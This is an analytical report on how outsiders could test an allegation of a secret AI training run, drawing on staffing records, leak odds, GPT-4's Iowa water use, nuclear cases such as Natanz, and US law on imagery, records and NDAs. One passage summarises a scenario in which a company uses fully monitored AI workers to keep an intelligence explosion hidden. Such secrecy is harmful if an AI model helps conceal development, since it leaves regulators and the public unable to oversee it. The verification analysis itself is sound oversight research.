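The search worked because it started from leaked names. An employee could make a similar search possible by revealing the code name of an alleged training run. If several profiles mentioned that name, with start dates around the right month, a project of that name would almost certainly exist. But it might not be a training run, since companies also give code names to products, experiments and office moves.

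### Building sites and data contractors

Building a new data center takes electricians, pipefitters and other workers, often in large numbers, and running it takes a smaller permanent staff. Contractors advertise these jobs locally, and some workers post about them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces. The workforce could be as useful as permits for finding an unknown site. A training run at an existing site would probably need no extra technicians. A technician who replaces a failed server usually can't see what it was computing.

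Developers pay outside firms to find contractors who produce training data by writing sample answers, comparing a model's responses or devising hard problems for it. A contractor who graded an unreleased model's answers would have direct evidence that the model existed.

A contractor who grades an unreleased model's answers may be seeing only a minor update to a released model, and could hardly tell from a few answers how much computing had gone into it. People usually grade a model's answers after pre-training, so a new grading contract could mean that the largest computation was already over. A run might also need no new contractors, because pre-training uses mostly existing text and the scoring in reinforcement learning can be automatic.

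### Researchers who stop publishing

It can be a clue when researchers suddenly stop publishing, as physicists working on nuclear fission did during the Second World War. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, regularly reviews the open scientific literature. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests doing the same for AI, but mainly to catch people who break the rules openly, for example by publishing forbidden research for ideological reasons. For covert projects, he relies more on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

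A 100-day run is short compared with the normal gaps between papers. If a researcher publishes two papers a year at random times, the chance of no paper in a given 100 days is

$$e^{-2 \times 100/365} \approx 58\%$$

Colleagues write papers together, and a single change in company policy can stop all ten such researchers from publishing. The chance that all ten are silent is therefore higher than the 0.4% it would be if they published independently, which makes their silence weaker evidence of a training run. Papers also tend to appear months after the work, so the team might keep publishing throughout the run and go quiet only after it ends.

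Publication records are better at showing where researchers went. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) used them to measure the movement of AI researchers from universities to companies. Such records normally show a move only once the researcher lists the new employer on a paper. Someone who joined a secret project and stopped publishing would still appear to be at the old job or disappear from the data.

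### How many people a run needs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted the contributors named in the published reports on three models or model families. OpenAI listed 287 contributors for GPT-4 (85 of them core), Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 (222 core), and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini (712 core).

The companies defined these groups differently, and none of the figures is the minimum for a training run. The lists probably leave out people who built or maintained the data centers, and the GPT-4 figures exclude Microsoft, which supplied the computing. But contributors to a model report may include people who tested the model or prepared it for release, and a secret run might not need them. The companies also had no reason to keep these teams small. A determined company could probably manage with fewer than GPT-4's 85 core contributors, but there is no good evidence of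 how many fewer.

The wider group of people with relevant skills is also fairly small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts it at hundreds to thousands of experts, including those who design and make chips. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development. A government could plausibly track where that many people worked, and might notice if dozens left several companies for an obscure new one. It would learn much less from this tracking about a secret run at OpenAI, because the people involved would still work there.

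### Whether a larger group can keep the secret

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls people the leakiest part of any security project. The argument can be put in a simple formula. If each of $N$ people has a probability $p$ of revealing the secret during the run, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

| People who know | Number | Chance of a leak if p = 0.1% | Chance of a leak if p = 0.5% |
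|---|---|---|---|
| A very small team | 10 | 1% | 5% |
| GPT-4's core contributors | 85 | 8% | 35% |
| All GPT-4 contributors | 287 | 25% | 76% |
| All Llama 3 contributors | 529 | 41% | 93% |
| All Gemini contributors | 1,254 | 71% | 99.8% |

The two values of $p$ are guesses, and they matter as much as the size of the group. If 287 people knew, one of them has spoken, and $p$ was 0.5%, there would be a 24% chance that the other 286 all stayed silent, so their silence would be moderately strong evidence against the allegation. If $p$ was 0.1%, the chance would be 75%, and their silence would be only very weak evidence against it.

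The formula also assumes that everyone involved thinks there is something to reveal. At a company that trains models all the time, hundreds of people might know about a run and consider it routine, while perhaps only a few executives and lawyers would know that it contradicted something the company had told a regulator. The number of people who could expose the run as undisclosed may therefore be much smaller than the number working on it.

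A company can also shrink the group on purpose. It can choose people it trusts, divide the work so that few of them see all of it, and monitor their computers. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that AI workers would make this much easier, because a company can monitor them completely and erase their memories. In its scenario, a very small team of scientists directs thousands of AI workers, and the company moves the employees they replace to other teams, so outsiders see no suspicious wave of departures. One reviewer doubted that companies would change so quickly or ignore their employees' wishes to that extent. The author found these objections reasonable but gave them little weight.

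In June 2026 Scher wrote that humans remained important in AI research, though he expected this to change substantially within several years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that even with automation, people may still lead the organisations, build and maintain the data centers, and oversee the AI systems. It also suggests that companies could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could remove that behaviour, but a person would have to do it and might disclose it.

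For now, an outsider can learn most from these records when the employee gives names. If the employee says that a team with a particular code name moved to a new city in March and hired a particular data contractor, profiles might confirm the code name, visa filings the city, and the contractor's own advertisements the kind of work. That would be good evidence that the team, the office and the contract existed. But the same records could appear if the team were making a small improvement to a model already on sale.

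## What outsiders saw of earlier secret projects

Some projects that began in secret later became public, so outsiders can now test the methods by checking which traces existed at the time. The best-documented AI case is GPT-4. Nuclear history has more detailed cases, including a site where satellite analysts published their conclusions before inspectors went in.

### GPT-4 and the water in Iowa

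OpenAI finished training GPT-4 at Microsoft's data centers in West Des Moines, Iowa, in August 2022 and announced the model in March 2023. *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft's water consumption* (O'Brien and Fingerhut, 2023), an Associated Press article, reported that these data centers took about 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022, the last full month of training. This was about 6% of all the water used in the district, according to the local utility.

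The figure covers everything Microsoft was running in the city, including its ordinary cloud services, so the training run's share has to be estimated. GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP would have needed about 21,000 A100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the H100, running for 100 days at 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision. At roughly 900 watts each, including a share of the server and network, they would have drawn 19 MW.

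Microsoft's total load in the city is harder to establish. Microsoft (2023) reported that its Iowa sites used 0.19 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of IT energy in 2022. Wisconsin Public Radio's *An Iowa City With Five Microsoft Data Center Complexes* (2025) gives their water use in 2024 as 68.5 million gallons. If the ratio was the same in both years, the average IT power in 2024 was

$$\frac{68.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ gallons} \times 3.785 \text{ L/gallon}}{0.19 \text{ L/kWh} \times 8{,}784 \text{ h}} \approx 155 \text{ MW}$$

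The load in 2022 was presumably smaller. If it was between 100 and 155 MW, the run accounted for 12 to 19% of that load and for 1.4 to 2.2 million gallons of the July water, about 1% of the district's total.

The published percentages seem inconsistent. If 11.5 million gallons was 6%, the district used about 192 million gallons in July 2022. But Wisconsin Public Radio gives Microsoft's share in 2024 as 2.62%, which implies a district total of 218 million gallons in an average month, yet July use should be well above average because people water their lawns. The district may have grown, or the utility may have calculated the two percentages differently, so the gallons are probably more reliable than the shares. Techstrong IT's *Microsoft Moves Ahead With Zero Water Data Centers in West Des Moines* also puts the 11.5 million gallons in the summer of 2023, when GPT-4 was already on sale, so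 an analyst who relied on that article would have missed the coincidence with the training run.

### The effect of summer heat

July is also when these data centers need the most water, whatever they are computing. They use outside air for cooling and evaporate water only when the temperature is above about 85 °F (29.4 °C). Microsoft said in 2023 that this happened less than 10% of the year, while Microsoft (2025) says less than 15%.

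Iowa's average daily high in July 2022 was 84.8 °F, almost exactly at the threshold, according to the State of Iowa's *Iowa Monthly Weather Summary* (2022). The Iowa Department of Agriculture's *Iowa Monthly Weather Summary* (2022) gives 82.7 °F for June, and the State of Iowa's summary gives 83.1 °F for August. If daily highs varied around these averages with a standard deviation of 6 °F, about 15 days would have passed the threshold in July, compared with 10 or 11 in June. The same chips doing the same work would have needed water on over 40% more days in July. The averages are statewide, so the exact numbers for West Des Moines would differ, but a two-degree difference this close to the threshold clearly has a large effect.

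The July figure looks ordinary compared with later years. Business Record's *Energy, water use under close watch as data centers expand in Iowa* reports that Microsoft takes between 2% and 7% of the water the utility pumps each month. According to Axios' *The three largest water users in West Des Moines* (2026), Microsoft, a shopping centre operator and a property company were the city's three largest water users throughout the previous five years.

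July 2022 looks more unusual when the number of sites is considered. Microsoft had three data centers in the city then and has five now, so its water use per site may have been high. But the city engineer told Wisconsin Public Radio that Microsoft takes 8 to 10 years to finish all the buildings on a campus, so the number of sites is a poor guide to the number of servers.

### Whether anyone could have known in 2022

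Two other clues existed at the time. Microsoft had announced in 2020 that it was developing a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips for OpenAI, though it refused to tell the Associated Press where. In 2022 the water utility, which had noticed the heavy water use and treated it as a supply problem, wrote that it would consider further Microsoft data centers only if they could significantly reduce peak use.

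Someone combining these clues might have listed West Des Moines as a possible site for the supercomputer. The water record could not have shown that a large run was under way, since hot weather and ordinary growth explained it just as well. Nobody seems to have published such an inference before the announcement.

The first public trace of GPT-4 was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used the model from February 2023, five weeks before GPT-4 was announced. Microsoft did not name the model until March. In a speech in late May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, revealed where it was trained. The Associated Press published the water figures in September, more than a year after training ended, when reporters already knew which city to ask about.

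With daily readings for a single building, an analyst might have been able to test the claim by comparing equally hot days before and after the alleged start of the run. Microsoft now publishes water and electricity use for its main locations, but only by financial year, which is too coarse to date a 100-day run.

### A model that its developer revealed by mistake

A more recent model became known through an accident. Fortune reported on 31 March 2026 that Anthropic had accidentally revealed an upcoming model called Mythos a few days earlier. (The company had since leaked the source code of its own programming tool as well.)

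Nobody seems to have predicted Mythos from power, chip or cloud records. That is unsurprising, because Anthropic already had ample computing capacity and had not yet published its accounts. The leak was good evidence that the model existed, but a model's name does not show where the company trained it or how much computing the training took.

### Natanz and Arak

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites near Natanz and Arak. Its *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), published that December, gives many details that others could check. It places the Natanz site 25 miles south-east of Kashan, with two underground halls of about 2.5 hectares each behind 2.5 metres of concrete. It also says that officials disguised the project as a programme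 against desertification and bought equipment through a front company.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, used the opposition's rough directions to search a commercial satellite company's archives and found an image of the Natanz site from 16 September 2002. *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) gives the size of the two largest underground buildings as about 190 by 170 metres, or 3.2 hectares each. The opposition's figure was about a fifth too low, close enough to suggest that the opposition had real information about the site.

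The group was less accurate about what the buildings were for. It said that the site would produce nuclear fuel, which the institute took to mean fuel fabrication, the manufacture of finished reactor fuel. The institute judged this unlikely. It thought Natanz was more probably an enrichment plant, where fast-spinning centrifuges raise the share of the type of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. (Enrichment is an earlier step in making most reactor fuel, so the opposition's statement was vague as well as misleading.)

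The institute based this judgement on the image "and other sources". Its founder, David Albright, said in FDD's *Assessing the U.S. Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Facilities* (2025) that the institute had been looking for a centrifuge plant for a couple of years, and that he had to use its own sources to establish that Natanz was one. The image was consistent with a centrifuge plant, but it probably would not have been enough to identify one for someone who had no idea what to expect.

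The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) settled the matter on 21 February 2003, six months after the press conference. Its officials saw about 160 centrifuges running without uranium in a small test plant, and parts for another 1,000. The visit had been due in December, according to the Arms Control Association. Even after the visit, Albright and Hinderstein could not say what many of the smaller buildings were for.

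Albright recalled finding the Arak site quickly, whereas Natanz "took some work". The opposition had described a plant with several 48-metre towers for producing heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons, and the institute recognised an unfinished heavy water plant in the image. According to the opposition, construction at Arak had begun in 1996. If so, towers that an analyst could identify from space went publicly unreported for up to six years because nobody outside government was looking there.

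### Who found Natanz first

The opposition group may not have been the original source. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), the nuclear analyst Jeffrey Lewis relies on a December 2002 report by the journalist Mark Hibbs. Hibbs's sources said American intelligence had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, partly because of high-resolution reconnaissance images, supported by information about purchases. They also said the United States had given the IAEA the coordinates in mid-2002. Lewis thinks somebody then leaked the information to the group, which got the plant's purpose wrong.

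Lewis also suspects that a human source helped the Americans. According to a book by the journalist Ron Suskind, they had recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the smuggling network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran. *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (Lewis, 2007) credits Corey Hinderstein of the Washington institute as the first to identify the plant's purpose publicly.

If Lewis is right, governments may have spotted Natanz by satellite before any informant reported it. But his accounts do not say whether the analysts found the building first or already knew what to look for from purchases or a person. People without access to secret intelligence had the allegation first and used it to find the image.

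### What remained uncertain after the inspection

Inspectors had confirmed that Natanz was an enrichment plant but could not confirm that it was part of a weapons programme. Iran said the plant would supply nuclear power stations, and the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for weapons.

Albright and Hinderstein estimated that the finished halls could hold about 50,000 centrifuges. At up to 5 separative work units (SWU, the measure of enrichment capacity) a year each, these could provide 250,000 SWU a year. This was far more than a weapons programme needed and less than half of the 600,000 that Iran's planned power stations would require, so the plant's size supported Iran's explanation. However, Iran could have made material for three bombs a year with only 10,000 SWU, or 4% of the total. The run of 5e26 FLOP would use a similarly small share of OpenAI's capacity, and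 in both cases outsiders cannot tell from the total capacity how a small part of it is being used.

Keeping a project secret also did not necessarily break a rule. The day after the institute published its images, the US State Department said that Iran had been "caught constructing a secret underground site", according to the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran*. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) pointed out that Iran's failure to disclose the site immediately did not violate its commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty if no nuclear material had yet been through the machines. The Arms Control Association reported that Iran had also told the IAEA in September 2002, after the press conference, that it was building new facilities. An undisclosed training run may similarly be real without breaking any promise.

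### A site that everyone missed, and a false alarm

While inspectors were investigating Natanz, Iran was hiding another enrichment project, Fordow. Albright said in 2025 that his institute, the IAEA and American intelligence had not known about it at the time. Iran had planned Fordow as part of a nuclear weapons programme that it shut down after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The American, British and French leaders revealed the plant publicly in September 2009, days after Iran had told the IAEA about it. Iran said the plant was for civil enrichment.

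Fordow was inside a mountain and much smaller than Natanz. It held no more than 3,000 centrifuges. If each took up one square metre, as Albright and Hinderstein assumed for Natanz, the centrifuges would need a twentieth of the floor space there. In March 2003 the pair had warned that Iran could build a small centrifuge plant that would be "extremely difficult to detect". Finding Natanz may have given some people false confidence. Albright described Iran's approach as admitting to 90% of the programme while hiding the other 10%.

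Inspectors had missed undeclared work before. Iraq, as Baker writes, nearly developed nuclear weapons in spite of inspections.

The American government later made the opposite mistake about Iraq. In 2002 it correctly said that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes, but claimed they were for building centrifuges. Albright asked centrifuge experts, including Gernot Zippe, one of the machine's inventors, who called the idea ridiculous. After the invasion, American investigators found no revived nuclear weapons programme and concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

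Albright's institute supported one nuclear allegation and doubted another in the same few months. In both cases it asked whether the equipment suited the alleged purpose.

### Flerov's inference from silence

Georgy Flerov was a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. In early 1942, while serving in the military, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found no response in the journals, and noticed that the leading American specialists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin in April, urging him to start a Soviet bomb project.

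Flerov's conclusion was right. American physicists had begun holding back papers on fission in 1940, and by early 1942 their government was working towards a bomb. The public learned of the project in August 1945, more than three years after his letter.

Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics in 1939, and researchers at many separate universities had stopped publishing on it during a war. This made a common cause likely, and secret weapons work was an obvious candidate, although many physicists had moved to radar or other war work and Flerov's own discovery might not have interested anyone. When a single AI company stops publishing, that is much weaker evidence of a secret project, because one change of policy can cause it.

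The Soviet government also had an earlier warning than Flerov's. Its spies had obtained British documents about a uranium bomb in the autumn of 1941, though Flerov had no way of knowing this. The documents contained technical details, while the journals could suggest only that a secret effort existed.

### How the cases compare

| Project | First clue for outsiders | Confirmation | Time hidden from the public |
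|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | A product, then the company's announcement | The company | 7 months after training ended |
| Mythos | The company's mistake | The company | Unknown |
| Natanz | Allegation by an opposition group | Satellite images, then inspectors | About 2 years from the start of construction |
| Arak | Allegation by an opposition group | Satellite images | About 6 years from the start of construction |
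| Fordow | Announcements by governments | Inspectors | At least 6 years after planning |
| American bomb project | Spies; separately, missing journal papers | Its use in war | About 3 years |

People or companies provided the first public clue in all six cases, sometimes without meaning to, although the first clue to Natanz inside the American government may have been physical evidence. The chip-smuggling cases described earlier fit the same pattern, since most became public through court cases and reporters. Colossus is a partial exception because neighbours and aerial photographs exposed the extra turbines, but the company's supercomputer in Memphis was already public knowledge.

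Once analysts had an allegation, satellite images were quite good at confirming that a site existed, and did so within four months at both Natanz and Arak. The images were convincing evidence of a site's purpose only at Arak. At Natanz, analysts also needed other sources to identify it. No image seems to have helped anyone discover either of the AI models.

Nuclear work is in some ways easier to investigate than an AI training run. Heavy water plants have tall towers, and centrifuges have few other uses. Albright and Hinderstein counted only about ten countries that could make centrifuges, which narrows the search for suppliers. Unlike a training run, which produces a file, nuclear work also produces material that inspectors can weigh and test.

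From above, the buildings at Natanz that housed the test plant were plain white-roofed halls without skylights or roof exhausts. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes the visual signs of weapons work as subtle, deliberately obscured and different at each facility. It also reports that thermal images helped confirm that a dormant North Korean reactor had probably restarted. A very large data center, with its rows of cooling units, may well be easier to recognise than a centrifuge plant.

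The greater difference is that an inspector inside the building can recognise an enrichment plant by its chain of centrifuges, but can't tell from racks of GB200s whether they are training a model. For this reason, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, treat unauthorised data centers and unauthorised training runs as separate violations. They think inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect the training runs.

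### Projects that nobody discovered

The table can include only projects that eventually became public. It shows how people found out about those projects, but not what share of secret projects outsiders discover, and it probably makes secrets look harder to keep than they are.

The same problem affects the clean record of the strongest nuclear inspection systems, because a country that cheated successfully would not appear in it. The record is also short, since Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations. Even if only three attempts were ever made, a system with a 37% chance of catching each one would catch all three about 5% of the time.

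Informants may also be overrepresented in this list, because a project with an unhappy employee is more likely to become known. Projects with a few loyal staff and an unremarkable building would be missing, and physical evidence would matter most for those.

Studying released AI models would avoid part of this problem, because companies announce them whether or not outsiders noticed the training. A researcher could take every large model released in a given period and check whether anyone had correctly identified its training run beforehand from physical or commercial records. Nobody seems to have done this. If no one had identified any of 30 training runs, and the cases were independent, the true detection rate would probably be below 10%. The result would apply only loosely to a run that a company never meant to announce. Such a run would have no product launch to leak, but an employee's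 allegation would give outsiders a reason to look.

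## Who may lawfully obtain the evidence

An employee's allegation gives people a reason to look for evidence, but the law allows some people to obtain more than others. A reporter can photograph a data center from the air but cannot read its electricity meter. The utility can, but it generally may not publish the readings. A regulator may have received confidential notice of the run that the company is denying, in which case the run is secret only from the public. Most of the sites discussed so far are in the United States, so American law matters most.

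### Journalists and researchers looking from above

Anyone may buy a commercial satellite image. American rules require the satellite's operator, rather than the buyer, to hold a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Since 2020 the agency has imposed the fewest conditions on satellites whose images are no better than those already on sale abroad. The government can order American operators to limit imaging to protect national security or foreign policy interests. A buyer mainly has to respect the seller's terms, which may restrict publication.

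Trade-secret law is a greater risk for someone who hires a plane. In March 1969 an unnamed client paid two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, to take 16 aerial pictures of DuPont's unfinished plant in Beaumont, Texas. DuPont had a secret process for making methanol, and parts of it were visible from the air during construction. In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970, republished by the World Intellectual Property Organization), a federal appeals court ruled that DuPont could sue even if the flight was legal. The court considered aerial photography an improper way to learn a secret that the company was taking reasonable care to protect, and said that a roof over the building site would have been an enormous expense.

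The court was predicting how Texas judges would rule, and it decided only that DuPont had a valid claim. But the official commentary on the model trade-secret law that most states have adopted still gives a flight over a competitor's unfinished plant as an example of improper conduct.

The photographer's purpose matters too. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), a case about government photographs, the U.S. Supreme Court majority noted that trade-secret laws could forbid photography only when the photographer intends to use the secrets. They would not stop an airline passenger or a mapmaking company from taking photographs.

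A researcher who counts finished cooling units to test an employee's claim therefore seems to run little risk, because the units are always visible and the researcher does not want to build a rival data center. A competing developer that paid for close pictures of a half-built hall, showing how the company arranged its cooling pipes and network cables, would be in much the same position as the Christophers' client. In the EU, the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 also protects journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest.

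The Federal Aviation Administration's standard rules for small drones require a pilot who flies for work to hold a certificate and to keep the drone in sight and normally within 400 feet of the ground. Some states add further limits. Texas restricts drone photography of private property for surveillance, and exempts university research but not journalism. It also bans low flights over power plants and substations, which stand beside many data centers. A federal appeals court upheld the Texas law in 2023 against a challenge by press photographers. A thermal flight like the one over the Southaven turbines might therefore be lawful in only some states.

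### Public records

Public-records laws apply to governments, so requesters can obtain only what a company has given to officials or what officials have written. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, an agency has 20 working days to respond but often takes much longer. It may withhold trade secrets and confidential business information.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information easier to use. A company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Information usually qualifies if the company keeps it private, at least if the government has promised to do the same. A chip count or a tenant's name in a federal filing would probably qualify.

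Air pollution data are an important exception. The Clean Air Act does not allow companies to keep emission data confidential, even as a trade secret, and an EU directive on environmental information contains a similar rule. The figures on a site's gas turbines are therefore among the hardest for a company to withhold.

Some state public records laws restrict access according to where the requester lives. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, gives a right of access only to its own citizens and to news organisations that circulate or broadcast there. The Supreme Court upheld this restriction in *McBurney v. Young* (2013). Tennessee, where Colossus 1 is located, also limits the right to its citizens. A researcher who lives elsewhere would need a local partner to make the request.

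### Confidentiality agreements with local officials

Developers often ask officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) before describing a project. Researchers in Virginia found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 data center projects, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) reports that four of seven major projects in Wisconsin had NDAs and that some officials knew of proposals more than a year in advance.

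An NDA is therefore weak evidence of a secret training run. Even if every site with such a run had an NDA and 81% of other sites did, as in Virginia, the likelihood ratio would be 1.24. Finding an NDA would then raise a 10% probability of a secret run to 12%.

A dispute in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, shows what these agreements conceal. In December 2024 the developer Applied Digital began signing NDAs with state officials for a project code-named Lightning and Pixel. At least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the local board that negotiated the deal eventually signed one. The board approved the project in April 2026 after little public discussion, and the state announced it in May. At a town hall in June, residents booed when officials and company representatives acknowledged that an environmental study would not be released.

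The campus will draw 300 MW in its first phase. At a PUE of 1.4, that could power a mixture of Nvidia chips equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, more than twice what the 5e26 FLOP run needs. The public did not learn of the campus until 17 months after the first NDAs, but it will not start operating until mid-2027 at the earliest, so the secrecy ended a year before any training could begin there.

Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, told NPR that the main reason for the NDAs was securities law, according to a report on Michigan Public. News of a future campus could move the company's share price, and the agreements help officials avoid accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. That concern is reasonable, but large projects can go ahead without NDAs. Officials in West Feliciana Parish refused to use them for a $10 billion data center and posted the signed contract online.

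An NDA binds the people who sign it and generally does not override a public-records law. Reporters used records requests to obtain at least 54 NDAs for various kinds of projects in Louisiana. Huangpu (2026), in *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*, found at least eight for data centers in Pennsylvania. One county's lawyer warned the developer that state transparency law would make the agreement pointless. The commissioner who signed it learned that Amazon would be the user, and the public found out anyway once the company bought the land and the county recorded the deed.

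In Hermantown, Minnesota, an environmental group's request produced hundreds of pages of correspondence about "Project Loon", some of it more than a year old, according to Route Fifty (2025). Requests work less well if officials never had the information or have destroyed it. SEJ's *Alabama Data Center NDA Required City to Destroy Records* describes an agreement in Bessemer that the city released only after environmental groups threatened to sue.

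The law on these agreements is changing, though not everywhere in the same direction:

- **New Jersey.** The state senate has passed a ban, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026) reported in October, but it is not yet law.
- **Pennsylvania.** In August the governor banned NDAs on data center projects for agencies he oversees. The state House had voted 171 to 31 to deny a tax exemption to data centers that use them, and the Senate had not acted by then.
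- **Florida.** Legislators dropped a proposed ban, as described by Perez (2026), in *Florida lawmakers pass bill to regulate tech companies’ data centers*. The resulting law lets cities and counties sign NDAs lasting up to 12 months, according to WUSF (2026).

Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI promised in 2026 to stop using NDAs with local governments. Saxena (2026) points out in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* that these promises do not always cover partners and contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. A developer that rents its data centers may therefore remain unnamed without signing an NDA itself.

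### Shipping records and leaked documents

US Customs and Border Protection makes information from ship manifests public, and commercial services sell it, often within days. A record normally names the sender and recipient and describes the goods. But an importer can ask Customs to withhold its name and those of its suppliers for two years, and can renew the request.

The disclosure rule also covers only ship manifests. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Panjiva v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2020) that the agency does not have to release aircraft manifests. AI servers are valuable and urgently needed, so many travel by air, and those assembled in Mexico can come by truck. A search of public shipping data that finds no chips for a company is therefore very weak evidence that the company received none.

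The most persuasive evidence, such as an internal log of the run, would probably have to come from an employee. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, employees are immune from trade-secret claims if they show documents in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not cover giving the same documents to a reporter.

The reporter has more protection. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court sided with a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded telephone call on a matter of public concern but had played no part in the recording. A reporter who helped an employee steal files would have much less protection.

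### Investors

Investors in a listed company receive accounts every quarter, usually within 45 days of the quarter's end. The company must also report an important contract within four business days if the contract is outside its ordinary business. Renting computing power may well be ordinary business for an AI developer, in which case the company generally has to file the contract only if its business depends substantially on it.

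Even then, the filed copy may be incomplete. Since 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has let companies redact terms without asking permission first, provided the terms are not material to investors and the company normally keeps them private. The company has to mark each redaction, and SEC staff can ask for the full text. An investor might therefore learn that a contract contains a delivery schedule but not when the chips will arrive, which someone checking the employee's dates would need to know.

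Shareholders of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, may also inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Amendments in 2025 limited this right mainly to formal documents, including board minutes and materials given to directors, which would be useful if the board had discussed the run. But training a model in secret is not wrongdoing in itself, so a shareholder would need some evidence that the company had misled investors or broken a rule.

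Large private investors and lenders can negotiate for much more access, including inspections and monthly accounts. They would normally have to promise not to share what they learn, and anyone who traded listed shares on leaked information could face insider-trading charges.

### Utilities and grid operators

A utility can measure the power it supplies to a data center as often as its instruments allow, but state rules and contracts usually prevent it from publishing an individual customer's consumption. In California, utilities publish totals for business customers in a ZIP code only if the group has at least 15 customers and none uses more than 15% of the total. If a data center drew 100 MW on average, the other businesses in its group would have to draw at least 567 MW combined for the utility to publish a total that included it.

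*Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) is the best-known ruling on detailed meter readings. The city-owned electric utility in Naperville, Illinois, recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes. A group of residents sued, and a federal appeals court held that collecting the readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution because the readings could reveal what people were doing at home. The court found the search reasonable because the city wanted to run its grid better and was not looking for evidence of crimes. The judges added that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or made them easier for the police to obtain.

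A meter would have to take at least 1,800 readings in each of those 15-minute periods to detect the training cycle. The ruling probably would not stop a utility from using one at a data center. Businesses have less constitutional protection than homes, and the amendment does not bind privately owned utilities unless they are acting for the government. The issue would be less clear if a city-owned utility, such as the one in Memphis, regularly gave such readings to investigators.

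Grid operators also exchange data to keep the network stable, normally under confidentiality rules. An engineer who noticed a strong one-second cycle at a customer's site could investigate it as a technical problem but usually could not disclose it publicly. Utilities may also know a site's size in advance. A 2025 Texas law requires customers with new loads of 75 MW or more to tell the utility about competing requests for power in the state and about their backup generators, but it does not require them to say what their computers will do.

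### Regulators

Regulators can enter places that journalists cannot, but the Fourth Amendment limits regulators' searches. In *Dow Chemical*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked for a second inspection of power plants at the company's 2,000-acre Michigan complex. Dow refused, and instead of seeking a warrant, the agency hired a photographer to take aerial pictures from as low as 1,200 feet.

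The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was not a search, reasoning that the outdoor areas of an industrial complex were more like an open field than the private ground around a house. The majority stressed that the inside of the buildings remained protected. It also suggested that officials might need a warrant to use equipment unavailable to the public, such as satellites.

That example is out of date, since anyone can now buy a satellite image. Justice Lewis Powell warned in his dissent that the majority's approach would erode privacy as technology advanced, and he was largely right about the outside of a data center. Officials already use commercial satellite images. *Deep Learning with Satellite Imagery to Enhance Environmental Enforcement* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Liu, 2020) describes how Massachusetts compared satellite images with permit records and identified 3,000 places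 where someone had filled in wetland without a permit. The same comparison could reveal turbines missing from an air permit.

Thermal images raise a harder legal question. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents had pointed a thermal camera at a house in Oregon and found that the garage roof was unusually hot. This, together with tips and electricity bills, helped them get a warrant, and they found marijuana growing under lamps. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled, again by five to four, that using the camera was itself a search because the agents had used a device that was not in general public use to learn about the inside of a home.

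The majority in *Kyllo* distinguished *Dow Chemical* because an industrial complex does not have the same protection as a home. An official who photographed hot cooling units on a data center's roof would therefore have a good argument that no warrant was needed, especially now that companies sell thermal drone surveys. The owner could reply that the heat reveals activity inside the building, and neither decision settles whether a warrant is required.

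The Clean Air Act authorizes the EPA to enter a site, copy the records that the law requires, inspect monitoring equipment and sample emissions, so the agency does not have to rely on photographs to investigate pollution. An inspector could find out when the turbines ran and how much they emitted, but would have no authority under the Act to examine a model.

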